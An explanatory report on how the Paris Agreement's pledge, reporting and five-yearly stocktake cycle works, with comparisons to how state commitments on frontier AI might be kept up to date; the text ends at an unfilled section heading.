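# Global stocktakes and rising pledges: the Paris Agreement's review cycle as a model for updating AI commitments

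## Two ways to keep a treaty's commitments up to date

The Paris Agreement is a legally binding treaty on climate change. Its parties aim to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. According to the UN climate secretariat's (UNFCCC) explainer *The Paris Agreement*, 195 parties adopted the treaty in Paris on 12 December 2015. It entered into force on 4 November 2016 and had 194 parties in January 2026. Each party sets its own climate targets. Every five years the parties review their collective progress and then submit new targets, which under the treaty should go further than the old ones. Diplomats often call this process a ratchet.

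The ratchet responds to a general problem with treaties. States base their commitments on the facts they have at the time, and those facts later change. The Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, became outdated in this way, both in its targets and in the list of countries they applied to. In 1997 its negotiators gave emission targets to industrialised countries and exempted developing ones. Nine years later China, which had no target, became the world's largest emitter of carbon dioxide, as Falkner recounts in *The Paris Agreement and the new logic of international climate politics* (2016). Meanwhile, emissions in Russia and other post-Soviet states fell without any effort to cut them, because much of their industry had closed after the end of communism.

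Governments have begun to make promises about advanced AI, where the facts change faster than in climate policy. Whether a review cycle like the Paris Agreement's could keep those promises current depends first on how it differs from the usual alternative, a treaty whose terms expire.

### Expiring commitments and standing treaties

In a fixed-term agreement, the commitments lapse on a set date unless the parties extend or replace them. Kyoto's first targets, which ran to 2012, worked this way, and so did New START, the treaty that capped US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. The end date forces the parties to negotiate again, and they can write what they have learned into a new text. But it also opens all the terms to renegotiation at once, including how the burden is shared, and the limits expire if the parties don't agree in time.

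The other design leaves the treaty in force and renews what the parties promise under it. Torres Gunfaus, Deprez and Kauffmann (2025), in *Paris+10 diagnosis*, a paper for the French policy institute IDDRI, point out that the Paris Agreement has no expiry date. The promises under it pass through a ratchet cycle: a repeating sequence of pledge, report, collective review and new pledge, in which each pledge should go further than the last. Three terms from the Paris version recur throughout:

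- A nationally determined contribution (NDC) is the climate plan, with targets, that each party sets for itself and submits every five years.
- The global stocktake is the five-yearly review. It assesses the progress of all parties together and does not grade any one of them.
- Progression is the expectation, in Article 4.3 of the treaty, that each new NDC goes beyond the party's current one.

The two designs differ most when the parties cannot agree. A fixed-term agreement ends unless the parties decide to continue it, while the Paris review continues unless they decide to stop it. Under Article 14 of the *Paris Agreement*, the parties hold a stocktake in 2023 and every five years thereafter unless they decide otherwise. Article 4.9 also requires each party to communicate an NDC every five years, without a new negotiation to trigger it.

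This does much more to ensure that governments update their pledges on time than to make those pledges ambitious. Lázaro Touza, Averchenkova and Briones (2026), in *From the Paris Agreement to the future of climate negotiations after COP30*, describe the treaty as a hybrid, with binding procedures and non-binding national targets. A government can therefore meet every deadline and still promise little. A ratchet's failure is also harder to notice than the lapse of a fixed-term agreement, which has a clear date, because all the ratchet's meetings can go ahead even if pledges stop rising.

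### From negotiated targets to national pledges

Before adopting the ratchet, climate negotiators tried a different approach. In the early 1990s they planned a series of treaties with ever stricter targets, modelled on the successful agreements to protect the ozone layer. The first, the Kyoto Protocol, required industrialised countries to cut emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels. When the talks turned to the years after 2012, countries fought over how to share the cuts. Canada left the treaty, and Japan and Russia refused new targets. Bodansky (2012), in *A Tale of Two Architectures*, counted 193 parties to the Protocol but only 38 countries with targets, excluding the United States, which never ratified. The countries that mattered most, the United States, China and India, had never accepted that international negotiations should set their targets.

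The 2009 conference in Copenhagen was the last big attempt to divide a global emissions total among countries. Negotiators settled on a path for world emissions and then tried to divide responsibility for it, according to UNU-WIDER, the UN University's development economics institute. After two weeks without a result, a small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, agreed on voluntary pledges instead. Most observers called the conference a failure, but Falkner argues that it prepared the way for Paris because large developing countries offered to act without waiting for rich ones to meet their existing commitments in full. At the 2013 conference in Warsaw, governments called on one another to put forward "intended nationally determined contributions" by early 2015, according to C2ES (2014), a US climate policy centre.

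In Paris, by contrast, the global total was the sum of whatever governments offered, and it was not enough. Falkner cites the UN climate secretariat's estimate that the first pledges would lead to 2.7°C of warming even if every government kept its promises. The negotiators knew the pledges fell short, and Lázaro Touza and colleagues give this as the reason for the five-year reviews. Getting every country to take part meant accepting weak first pledges, and the ratchet was supposed to make up the difference later. Falkner was wary of relying on later increases, since governments tend to announce high aims and put off hard decisions.

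### The bodies of the climate regime

The system's legal basis is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992. The ecbi, an initiative that supports climate negotiators from developing countries, calls it the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. People also use "UNFCCC" to mean the convention's secretariat, the permanent staff who organise the meetings, compile reports and keep the public registry of NDCs.

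The convention's supreme body is the Conference of the Parties (COP), which meets once a year. Its name is also used for the whole event, which UNFCCC's *What are United Nations Climate Change Conferences?* describes as one of the largest international meetings in the world. The Paris Agreement has its own decision-making body, the CMA, which is in effect the COP sitting as the assembly of the Paris treaty. The CMA meets at the same conference, but only parties to the Paris Agreement may take its decisions, while other members of the convention can observe. A third body, the CMP, does the same job for the Kyoto Protocol. The November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, was COP31, CMP21 and CMA8 at the same time, as Kung explains in *Cop 31 presidencies outline mode of work for final stretch of talks* (2026).

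Two subsidiary bodies do the preparatory work for these decisions, one on scientific and technological advice (SBSTA) and the other on implementation (SBI). They meet twice a year, once in Bonn and once at the COP, according to UNU's *5 Facts About the Subsidiary Bodies of the Bonn Climate Change Conference*. In Antalya they closed late on 14 November, and the COP, CMP and CMA convened at 1 a.m. the next day to take up the issues the two bodies had left unresolved. The chairs of the subsidiary bodies also write the guiding questions for each global stocktake.

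The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a separate, UN-backed body that assesses climate research. The stocktake relies heavily on its work because Article 14 requires the parties to take stock in the light of the best available science. This has led to a dispute over dates, since a review on a fixed date is much less useful if the evidence arrives after it. *COP31 Deadlock Persists As Countries Launch New 'Climate Reality Check'* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that several vulnerable countries want the IPCC's next major reports in time for the second stocktake. Russia, Saudi Arabia and China, among others, object that the schedule is too compressed and could shut out scientists from developing countries. *Global Stock Take 2 at COP31* (Roychowdhury, 2026) found the same split, with every country accepting that the review must rest on the best science but disagreeing about when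 that science should arrive.

The parties normally decide by consensus, so a minority can block a text. In Antalya, the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the hosts' proposed overall deal in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The second stocktake had already opened on schedule a few days earlier. This is limited evidence in favor of a standing calendar, because opening a review is easier than agreeing on what follows from it, and governments do not have to agree on that until 2028.

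### The cycle in dates

The steps so far, and those still to come, fall as follows.

- **2015:** The parties adopt the Paris Agreement, with a first set of national pledges already on the table.
- **2020–2021:** Governments submit new or updated NDCs, the first round under the five-year rhythm.
- **2021–2023:** The first global stocktake runs and ends at COP28 in Dubai. There, as WRI (the World Resources Institute, a research organisation) records, countries agree to triple renewable energy capacity and to transition away from fossil fuels.
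- **2025:** New NDCs are due, the first that a stocktake could inform. C2ES (2025) treats this as the end of the first "ambition cycle", its name for the ratchet cycle.
- **2026–2028:** The second stocktake runs from CMA8 in November 2026 to CMA10 in November 2028. Its expert phase starts in June 2027, according to UNFCCC's *The second global stocktake*.
- **2030:** The next NDCs are due, and the sequence starts again.

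The review cycle is slow. Governments and others have until 28 February 2027 to submit material for the second stocktake, and the pledges it informs are due in 2030. Information submitted at the start of the process can therefore take about three years to affect a commitment. But Article 4.11 allows a party to strengthen its NDC at any time. In 2022 the parties used a COP decision to request stronger 2030 targets by the end of 2023, without waiting for the next scheduled round.

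*Preparing the ground for the second global stocktake*, an OECD working paper, describes a good deal of change since the first stocktake. Climate impacts, geopolitical tension and financial stress have worsened, but new technology offers cheaper ways forward. Still, much of what climate policy deals with changes slowly. Carbon dioxide can stay in the atmosphere for a century, and existing power, transport and city infrastructure locks in decades of further emissions. With a review every five years, there is a reasonable chance that the problem will still be recognisable from one review to the next.

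### Which AI commitments the comparison concerns

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering medical questions and planning research, whereas older systems handled one. Commitments here are promises by states about how developers build and release frontier models. A government might promise that every developer on its territory will test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, or that it will share the results with other governments. A company's own safety policy does not count as a commitment in this sense, although a state could base its promise on one.

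Governments took several steps in this direction in the autumn of 2026. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). That month the US and Chinese presidents also agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl and unrelated to the climate treaty, followed on 10 November. Its signatories hold that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Anyone who wants to turn these declarations, calls and plans to talk into firmer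 commitments will have to decide how to keep those commitments up to date.

Such commitments go out of date quickly, partly because "frontier" is a relative word. Developers release stronger models several times a year, so a promise about frontier models soon applies to systems its drafters never saw, and the safeguards they chose may not suit those systems. The drafters could instead define the term with a number, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model. That definition is precise, but once developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, a model that ought to be covered falls below the threshold. A list of countries or companies goes out of date, as Kyoto's did, once somebody not on it catches up. Climate negotiators at least have a stable unit, since a tonne of carbon dioxide will be the same in 2030 as it was in 2015. In AI, even the terms are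 changing. After the September meeting, the White House said the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence".

Some promises about AI should last longer. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule does not depend on what the latest model can do, though a decision about how much involvement is enough might. Promises that name a class of models, a test or a threshold need renewal most. If governments made one in November 2026 and put it on the Paris timetable, they would not have to renew it until November 2031.

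## What countries pledge and how the pledges are tracked

The Paris Agreement has few rules about how large the cuts in an NDC must be and many more about when governments submit it, what they explain in it and how they report on it afterwards. Article 4 covers the pledge and Article 13 covers the reporting.

### The duties in Article 4

Under Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement, each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive nationally determined contributions (NDCs) that it intends to achieve. Parties also "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures" aimed at achieving them. Mitigation means cutting emissions or increasing the amount that forests and other sinks absorb.

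Each government prepares its NDC through whatever domestic process it chooses, then communicates it by sending it to the secretariat, which enters it in a public registry. The meaning of "maintain" was less obvious, so the treaty's compliance committee decided that a party maintains an NDC as long as the registry holds one whose time frame covers the present date. According to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026), which covers the committee's July 2026 session, all 194 parties passed this test, even though 45 of them had not yet submitted the new NDC due in February 2025. Their earlier pledges had not expired, and a government that misses the deadline for its next pledge remains under its last one.

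Article 4.3 expects each new NDC to go beyond the party's previous one, which is called progression, and to reflect the party's "highest possible ambition" in light of its responsibilities, capabilities and national circumstances. A country that pledged very little in 2015 and slightly more in 2020 meets the test of progression but may still fall far short of what it could do now.

Under the five-year interval in Article 4.9, the next round of NDCs is due on 11 February 2030 unless the parties decide otherwise, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). Many governments missed the last deadline. C2ES's *10 Years of the Paris Agreement* (2025) counted 64 new NDCs by 27 October 2025, more than eight months after the deadline. Less than four weeks later, the parties' decision at COP30 in Belém put the number at 122, according to UNFCCC's *Report of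 the Conference of the Parties* (2026). Governments seem to work towards the conference, where other governments and the press are watching, rather than towards the formal deadline.

Article 4.11 lets a party strengthen its NDC at any time. It is the legal basis for off-cycle updates, which are changes to a pledge between scheduled rounds. The article gives no equivalent right to lower a pledge, but it also sets no penalty for doing so.

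### What a party must achieve and what it must attempt

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on states' duties under climate law, at the request of the UN General Assembly. The court applied a distinction, common in international law, between obligations of result and obligations of conduct. An obligation of result requires a state to achieve a particular outcome, and a state that does not is in breach however hard it tried. An obligation of conduct requires a state to make a proper effort.

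The court held that parties have obligations of result to prepare, communicate and maintain NDCs, to submit one every five years, and to account for it. Pursuing domestic measures is an obligation of conduct, so parties must make their best efforts to reach their targets but do not guarantee that they will. Their measures must be "reasonably capable" of meeting those targets. The court gave the example of a national system with legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement.

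On the court's reasoning, a country's duty under the Paris Agreement concerns its effort to meet its pledge. A government that pledges a 40% cut, passes the necessary laws, pays for inspectors and enforces the rules has probably complied, even if emissions fall by only 30%. A government that makes the same pledge and does nothing has breached the treaty, even if it reaches the target because a recession closes its steelworks. Under the Kyoto Protocol the positions would be reversed, because the targets themselves were binding. The court noted that missing a Kyoto target may be an internationally wrongful act, meaning a breach for which a state is legally responsible.

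Efforts to cut emissions must extend to private companies, because they produce many of the emissions. Governments that make promises about frontier AI would be in a similar position, since companies build nearly all of the models. A government can keep a promise to require safety tests before release by passing a law, but it cannot guarantee that no released model will ever cause serious harm. Drafters who want binding AI commitments would benefit from deciding early which clauses promise actions a government can take and which promise outcomes it cannot guarantee.

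### How free governments are to choose their targets

Several states told the ICJ that the content of an NDC was entirely up to the party, and the treaty's text gave them a reasonable case. Article 4.2 sets no requirements for content, and Article 4.3 uses "will" where a clear legal duty would normally use "shall". The whole system also relies on pledges that are called "nationally determined".

The court disagreed and read "will" as prescriptive, so each party's NDCs must become more demanding over time. It also reasoned that the rules requiring parties to explain their pledges clearly and account for them consistently would be meaningless if a party could pledge whatever it liked. Compliance therefore depends on an NDC's content as well as on submitting it on time. Each party must do its utmost to make its NDC reflect its highest possible ambition, and all parties' NDCs together must be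 capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

The 1.5°C limit is only the second half of the treaty's double goal, but the court treated it as the primary goal because the parties had described it that way in later conference decisions, at Glasgow in 2021 and Dubai in 2023. Under the general law of treaties, courts take into account later agreements among the parties about what a treaty means. The goal therefore became stricter without an amendment, new signatures or new ratifications. This is one of the more useful parts of the opinion for keeping commitments current, because it shows that parties to a treaty with a yearly decision-making meeting can update it through that meeting's decisions as well as through their pledges. This can also work against a government that accepted the original wording and did not expect a conference text to change its force.

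The court's standard applies to all NDCs collectively, but the duty falls on each party individually, so if 194 NDCs add up to too little, the standard doesn't settle which of them are unlawful. The court listed factors for judging each party, including its past emissions, level of development and national circumstances, but it didn't assign them weights or say precisely what counts as a progression. Any government can reply that its own share is fair and that the others are responsible for the shortfall, which is more or less the argument that negotiators failed to resolve in Copenhagen. The opinion probably has most force in flagrant cases, such as a rich country that weakens its target without giving a reason, and it leaves much undecided in the many cases that are less clear.

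Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) says that the opinion is not binding but that its legal significance is far from symbolic. Nobody can enforce it directly against a government, but litigants can cite it in national courts, and negotiators can cite it when told that NDCs are a purely domestic matter.

### Why progression is hard to judge

It can be difficult to tell whether a new pledge goes further than the old one, even when both are stated as percentage cuts. A percentage cut is relative to a baseline, often the country's estimated emissions in a past year, and governments recalculate that estimate when they get better data or change their methods.

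Take an imaginary country that measures its targets against its emissions in 2005, in millions of tonnes (Mt).

| | First pledge | Second pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated emissions in 2005 | 100 Mt | 120 Mt |
| Promised cut by 2030 | 40% | 45% |
| Emissions allowed in 2030 | 60 Mt | 66 Mt |

Allowed emissions are B × (1 − r), where B is the baseline and r is the promised cut. The cut rose by five percentage points, but the baseline rose by a fifth, so the country may now emit 6 Mt more than under its first pledge. To hold its emissions to the original 60 Mt, it would have to promise a cut of at least 50% (1 − 60/120).

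Whether this amounts to backsliding depends on why the baseline changed. If new satellite images showed that farmers cleared more forest in 2005 than anyone had thought, while the estimate of today's emissions stayed the same, the second pledge is weaker, because the higher baseline lets the country emit more. If instead the statisticians had overlooked a source, such as leaking gas pipelines, that released 20 Mt in 2005 and still does, the second pledge is clearly stronger. The first pledge didn't cover the pipelines. With them included, it would have allowed up to 80 Mt in total, compared with the new limit of 66 Mt. The headline figures are identical in both cases, so an outsider needs the inventory, the national account of emissions by source, to tell them apart.

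Brazil's successive NDCs show how revising a baseline can weaken a pledge. The first, from 2016, gave a figure for 2030 of 43% below 2005 levels. It put 2005 emissions at 2.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts all greenhouse gases to one scale, so the target came to about 1.2 billion tonnes. In 2020 the government resubmitted the same 43% but used a revised 2005 estimate of about 2.8 billion tonnes, which raised the target to roughly 1.6 billion. In 2022 it increased the cut to 50%, against another revised baseline of about 2.56 billion tonnes. That allowed about 1.28 billion tonnes, still some 80 million more than the original pledge.

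Brazil corrected this in 2023 with an off-cycle update, after a change of government. The update raised the cut to 53% and, more usefully, stated the limit as 1.2 billion tonnes in 2030, which makes later baseline changes much easier to spot. Article 4.11 worked here, but only once Brazil had a government that wanted to use it.

Some pledges set no fixed limit on emissions, which makes them harder to compare. A country may instead promise to cut its emissions per unit of economic output. If it promises a 45% cut and its economy triples over the period, its emissions can rise by 65% (0.55 × 3 = 1.65) and it will still meet the target. Other countries promise a cut relative to a forecast of what they would have emitted without new policies, so a high forecast makes the target easier to meet. Many developing countries make part of their pledge conditional on foreign finance. When a government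 switches from one type of target to another between rounds, comparing the two requires assumptions about growth, and those assumptions can determine which target looks stronger.

An AI pledge could go wrong in the same way. A government could promise to test 80% of the frontier models on its territory, then 90% in the next round, and still commit to testing fewer models because it had narrowed its definition of "frontier". If ten models met the first definition and only six meet the second, the commitment falls from eight models to five or six.

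### What each pledge must explain, and how far ahead it looks

The parties tried to deal with some of this through disclosure. Article 4.8 requires each party to provide the information needed for "clarity, transparency and understanding", in line with the parties' later decisions. The details are in the "Paris rulebook", which the parties adopted in Katowice in 2018. Because Article 4.8 refers to such decisions in binding terms, the ICJ gave it as an example of a treaty provision through which a conference decision can create legal duties. Under the rulebook, an NDC should come with information on:

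- the reference point, including the base year, its value, the data sources and the circumstances in which the party may revise the value
- the time frame, and whether the target applies to a single year or to several
- the sectors and gases that the target covers
- the planning process behind the pledge
- the assumptions and methods for counting emissions
- why the party considers the pledge fair and ambitious, and how it has addressed progression
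- how the pledge contributes to the aims of the treaty.

The item on revising the reference value is meant to address the baseline problem. If a submission is complete, anyone can calculate whether the limit has gone up. But each party writes its own explanation of why its pledge is fair and counts as a progression. The rulebook has no formula for judging either claim, so it makes a weak pledge easier to see but leaves any objection to others.

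The parties also had to agree on how far ahead to set their targets. Some of the first NDCs had targets for 2025 and others for 2030, which made them hard to add up. Article 4.10 required the parties to consider common time frames at their first meeting as the CMA, but they did not agree on them until Glasgow in 2021. The Glasgow decision encourages parties to submit an NDC in 2025 that runs to 2035, one in 2030 that runs to 2040, and so on every five years. Because the decision only encourages this, a government can pick another end year without breaking any rule.

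Under this pattern, each pledge covers ten years and governments submit a new one every five, so pledges overlap. The NDC that a government submitted in 2025 mainly sets its course for the years after 2030, while its earlier pledge still covers the years before. This lets companies building power stations see further ahead, but it also means that new evidence mostly affects the distant target. If a stocktake finds that emissions in the current decade are too high, governments can change their promises for that decade only by reopening pledges they have already made.

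Work on the form of NDCs has since stalled. The parties planned further guidance on the "features" of NDCs, roughly the characteristics that every pledge should share. They could not agree on any guidance at COP31 in Antalya, according to Chatterjee and Kung (2026) in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group. Under the draft rules of procedure, the unfinished item goes automatically onto the next session's agenda. The 2018 rules stay in force in the meantime.

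### From the pledge to the report

Once an NDC is in the registry, countries track it through the enhanced transparency framework, the treaty's rules for national reports and their expert review. Article 13 requires the parties to run the framework in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner", with flexibility for developing countries that need it.

The basic document is the biennial transparency report, which each government submits every two years. It contains the national emissions inventory, compiled with IPCC-accepted methods, and the information needed to track progress towards the country's NDC. Developed countries must also report the finance and technology they have provided to poorer ones. The first reports were due at the end of 2024. The second are due on 31 December 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*, though the least developed countries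 and small island states may report at their own discretion. By May 2026 about 40 parties had filed inventories for this second round. Nearly all were industrialised countries, which have long experience of compiling inventories.

A team of international experts then reviews the report. They consider how the party is implementing its NDC, check whether the information follows the common guidelines and list areas for improvement. Developing countries can also get help in working out which skills and systems they lack. The experts can point out errors in a government's data, such as a wrong cattle count, but the guidelines forbid them to make political judgements or to assess whether the NDC is adequate.

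The review is still a substantial exercise. By 30 September 2025, when reviews of some 45 parties had begun or finished, UNFCCC's *BTR Review Newsletter* had recorded 335 expert participations, or seven to eight per party. China's first report went through review that month. China had no target under Kyoto, but it now submits its figures to foreign specialists on the same basis as Germany or Japan. Accepting a similar review for AI would be a considerable concession, because governments and companies have strong reasons to keep technical details secret.

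After the expert review, every party must take part in what the treaty calls the "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress", in which other governments question it. In June 2026, 37 parties, including China, Brazil, Japan and the United Kingdom, presented their reports in Bonn over four working sessions. UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026) reports that 25 parties asked them 148 questions, an average of four per presenter. About half the questions were about national climate policies and how parties were carrying out their NDCs, and a fifth were about the legal and administrative arrangements for reporting. Delegates also held 14 rounds of informal five-minute conversations.

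Although four questions is not a severe examination, a minister or senior official has to prepare answers on the country's own figures and give them in front of people who know the subject. Brazil's delegation told the meeting that such sessions make each party's progress more visible to the others. It is difficult to say after so few rounds how much this changes what governments do at home. One possible drawback is that governments that expect close questions will choose targets they are sure to meet.

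### How many parties have gone through each stage

The most recent totals come from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a 19 November draft of the overall deal that failed in Antalya. The compliance committee's July report has the latest figures in a finished document.

| | COP30 decision, November 2025 | Committee report, 10 July 2026 | COP31 draft, 19 November 2026 (not adopted) |
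|---|---|---|---|
| Parties with a new NDC | 122 | 149 | 167 |
| First biennial reports | 119 | at least 133 | 140 |
| Expert reviews | 50 expected by year-end | 84 | 112 |
| Parties in multilateral questioning | 12 | 49 | 80 |

The July figure for reports counts the 105 parties, out of the 119 that had to report, that had submitted everything required, plus 28 least developed countries and small island states that had reported voluntarily. The draft's figures are plausible as a continuation of the July ones. The committee expected 37 more parties to take questions in Antalya, which would have brought the total to 86, close to the draft's 80. Negotiators rejected the draft over what it left out on fossil fuels and finance, not over these counts.

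Participation has grown, and by November only 27 parties had not submitted a new NDC. The later stages are slower. By the committee's count, 108 parties would still have to answer questions about their first report even if every party scheduled for Antalya took part. Their second reports are due within weeks, and questioning on those is supposed to start at the end of 2027. Some committee members worried about the backlog, and the committee stressed that the expert reviews need enough money to keep pace.

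The delay makes the questioning less useful. Reports due at the end of 2024 mostly contain emissions data up to 2022, so a government that presents its first report in 2027 will be answering questions about emissions from five years earlier. This is a minor problem in climate policy. It would be a bigger one for frontier AI, because a review in late 2026 with the same delay would cover models from before the release of ChatGPT.

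### The committee that cannot punish

Article 15 sets up the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee, which deals with parties that don't meet their obligations. It has 12 members, two from each of the five UN regions, one from the small island states and one from the least developed countries. The treaty describes it as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can't impose fines or trade measures, or suspend a party's rights under the treaty.

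The committee opens a case on its own initiative when a party has no NDC, has missed a mandatory report, has not taken part in the multilateral questioning or, if it is a developed country, has not sent its regular forecast of climate finance. A party may also bring its own problems to the committee, but not another party's. The committee needs a party's consent to discuss "significant and persistent" inconsistencies between that party's reports and the guidelines, and in July 2026 its members were still working out criteria for these. At the end of a case, the committee can talk with the party, help it find support, recommend an action plan or issue a finding of fact.

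Much of the committee's work is writing letters. At the July meeting it considered replies from 16 parties about their NDCs and from three about their reports. It decided to write again to those that had promised a submission by a certain date and then missed it. It consulted with one party by video link because it had no money to meet in person. Twelve parties had not answered any of its messages. Members disagreed over whether to publish those parties' names, as they had at the previous meeting in March, and postponed the question to September. Anybody can already work out from the public registry which countries have no new NDC, so the dispute was only over naming those that had not replied to the committee.

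Ten parties submitted their NDCs between the March and July meetings, and the committee closed those cases. Some may have responded to the reminders, but late pledges were coming in anyway, and the committee's report doesn't show which parties the reminders prompted. According to C2ES, about 59 cases were still open by August 2026, which matches the July totals of 45 parties without a new NDC and 14 with missing reports.

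A mild procedure makes sense for many of these parties. Some told the committee that constraints and challenges had delayed them, and fining a small, understaffed ministry would not help it produce an emissions inventory. The committee has prepared a guide to the help available for writing NDCs and reports. However, a letter does little to deter a wealthy government from choosing not to comply.

The larger gap concerns ambition, because no body within the treaty has the job of deciding whether a particular NDC is a progression. The ICJ held that the content of an NDC matters for compliance, but the committee's rules bar it from examining that content when it takes up a missing or late submission. Expert reviewers may not assess a target's adequacy either, and the stocktake covers only the parties' collective progress. As a result, the committee will contact a party that submits a stronger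 pledge six months late, but not one that submits a weaker pledge on time.

The Kyoto Protocol had stricter compliance rules than the Paris Agreement. If a country exceeded its emissions target, the enforcement branch could deduct the excess, plus 30% of it, from the country's allowance for the next period. The penalty worked only if the country accepted a target for that period. Canada, whose emissions were well above its target, withdrew from the Protocol before the penalty could apply.

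## How the first global stocktake worked

In the global stocktake, the parties to the Paris Agreement judge only whether their combined efforts are enough. Nobody in the agreement's institutions may tell a government that its pledge is too small. The first stocktake opened in Glasgow in November 2021 and ended with a negotiated decision in Dubai in December 2023.

### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14 of the treaty, the parties periodically assess their "collective progress" towards its goals. They must consider emission cuts, adaptation to a warmer climate, and the finance, technology and training that poorer countries need for both. The review should be "comprehensive and facilitative", so it is meant to help governments rather than blame them. The parties must also take into account equity and the best available science.

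The article also connects the review to the pledges. The outcome "shall inform Parties in updating and enhancing" their actions, in a manner each party determines for itself. This wording requires a government to take the outcome into account when it writes its next NDC, but the government may still decide to change very little.

The parties settled the details in Katowice in December 2018, in decision 19/CMA.1, which appears in UNFCCC's *Compilation of mandates and provisions related to the Global stocktake* (2023). They divided the stocktake into three phases:

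- information collection, in which the secretariat and others gather and summarise evidence
- technical assessment, in which experts and delegates weigh that evidence
- consideration of outputs, the political phase, in which governments discuss what follows from it.

They also limited what the review could conclude. Its outputs must have "no individual Party focus" and must not prescribe policies. This protects governments that are doing badly, which probably made the review easier for all governments to accept. With 194 parties, a collective shortfall doesn't single out any one government. A collective review of frontier AI would protect governments less, because developers in a handful of countries build nearly all of the models. A finding that "the parties" test too little would in practice be about two or three governments.

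Equity was more contentious in Katowice. The parties promised to consider it throughout the stocktake, but in a "Party-driven" way, and the fairness claims they listed as evidence are the ones governments make in their own NDCs. India entered a reservation, saying the decision did not put equity into operation, according to the Third World Network. A bloc called the Like-minded Developing Countries complained that developed countries had resisted a fuller treatment. The objection had some substance, because scientists could estimate how far global emissions had to fall, but governments had no agreed method for dividing the cuts, and the new rules did not require anyone to produce one.

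### Collecting the evidence

The first phase ran from November 2021 to June 2023, overlapping with the expert phase so that delegates could ask for more information. According to UNFCCC's *The First Global Stocktake*, the secretariat wrote four synthesis reports for this phase, on the state of greenhouse gas emissions, the state of adaptation efforts, the overall effect of the NDCs, and the flow of finance and other support. Specialist committees under the convention, such as those on technology and finance, added reports on their own areas.

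Governments, UN agencies, cities, companies and campaign groups could also submit material. By the end, the organisers had a searchable database of more than 1,800 documents, according to *The Impact of Process Innovations in the Technical Dialogue* (Peringer and Rietig, 2024), a study of the expert phase by a mediation specialist and an academic. Most delegations could not read that much. A few governments later suggested that every submission include a one-page summary, and some proposed using AI to make the material easier to search.

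The main scientific source was the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report. It was ready in time partly because the 2018 rules allowed the expert phase to run for two or three sessions of the subsidiary bodies, depending on when the IPCC published. The phase ran for three, and the IPCC released its final synthesis in March 2023, before the last session. The current argument over the dates of the next IPCC reports is about whether they will be ready in time for the second stocktake.

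The stocktake had to run largely without the treaty's own national reports. Article 13 intends those reports partly to inform the stocktake, but the first biennial transparency reports were not due until the end of 2024, a year after it finished. The secretariat relied instead on NDCs, older kinds of national report and outside research, much of which came from rich countries. In UNFCCC's *Experience and lessons learned in relation to conducting the first global stocktake* (2024), a summary of governments' and observers' views on the process, many parties said that developing countries were largely underrepresented in the sources. A similar cycle for AI would work better if national reports started early enough for the first review to use them.

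### The technical dialogues

The expert phase centred on three meetings called technical dialogues, held in Bonn in June 2022, Sharm el-Sheikh that November and Bonn again in June 2023. The rules required two co-facilitators, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. The parties chose Harald Winkler of South Africa and Farhan Akhtar of the United States.

Delegates at UN climate meetings usually read out prepared statements, often on behalf of a whole bloc. A former negotiator told Peringer and Rietig that people mostly talk at or over one another. Winkler and Akhtar tried to change this. They kept some plenary sessions and round tables, but they also held "world cafés", in which participants moved between small tables, joining the 30-minute discussions that interested them.

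Experienced facilitators, most from outside the delegations, guided the small groups. They kept the list of speakers, checked that people had understood one another and identified the main points. At the last meeting, participants at some tables had to advise an invented person, such as a farmer or a bank president. The tables hid people's name tags, so it was sometimes hard to tell whether a speaker represented a government. The most popular world cafés took place in cafeterias.

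World cafés took up 11 of the 85 scheduled hours and small-group round tables another 12, together about a quarter of the total. Participants still thought highly of them. They told Peringer and Rietig that they had heard franker discussion than usual, learned more facts and met people they went on to work with. Observers from outside government spoke on nearly equal terms with delegates, which is rare in these talks.

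The study rests on about a dozen interviews and the two researchers' observations. They had earlier written a guide to using mediation in climate talks, so they were already sympathetic to the approach. But the governments' submissions broadly support the study's findings. Almost all parties called the dialogues robust and inclusive, according to UNFCCC's lessons report, and some found the world cafés more productive than formal settings.

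Some of the complaints were practical. The dialogues were in English, and some delegates who struggled with it gave up and left. In Sharm el-Sheikh, people had to drag heavy chairs into awkward circles in rooms with poor acoustics. The organisers collected 80 posters and put on a showcase of 30 videos and other creative projects, which none of the people interviewed had gone to see. Some governments said there were too many people at each table and too little time, and that note-takers had trouble recording what people said.

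Some people worried that participants with business interests were steering the conversation towards their own gain. This problem would be worse in a technical dialogue on AI. The organisers would have to include AI companies, which hold much of the evidence about their own models, and those companies would be discussing rules that apply to themselves.

Participants also disagreed about whether they were at the dialogues to assess progress or to encourage one another to do more. An observer who came to hear how far countries had got with building skills and institutions found the meeting more like a training exercise. In submissions to the UNFCCC afterwards, a few governments said the discussions had paid too much attention to the future, while a few others said they had mostly looked back.

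### What the experts concluded

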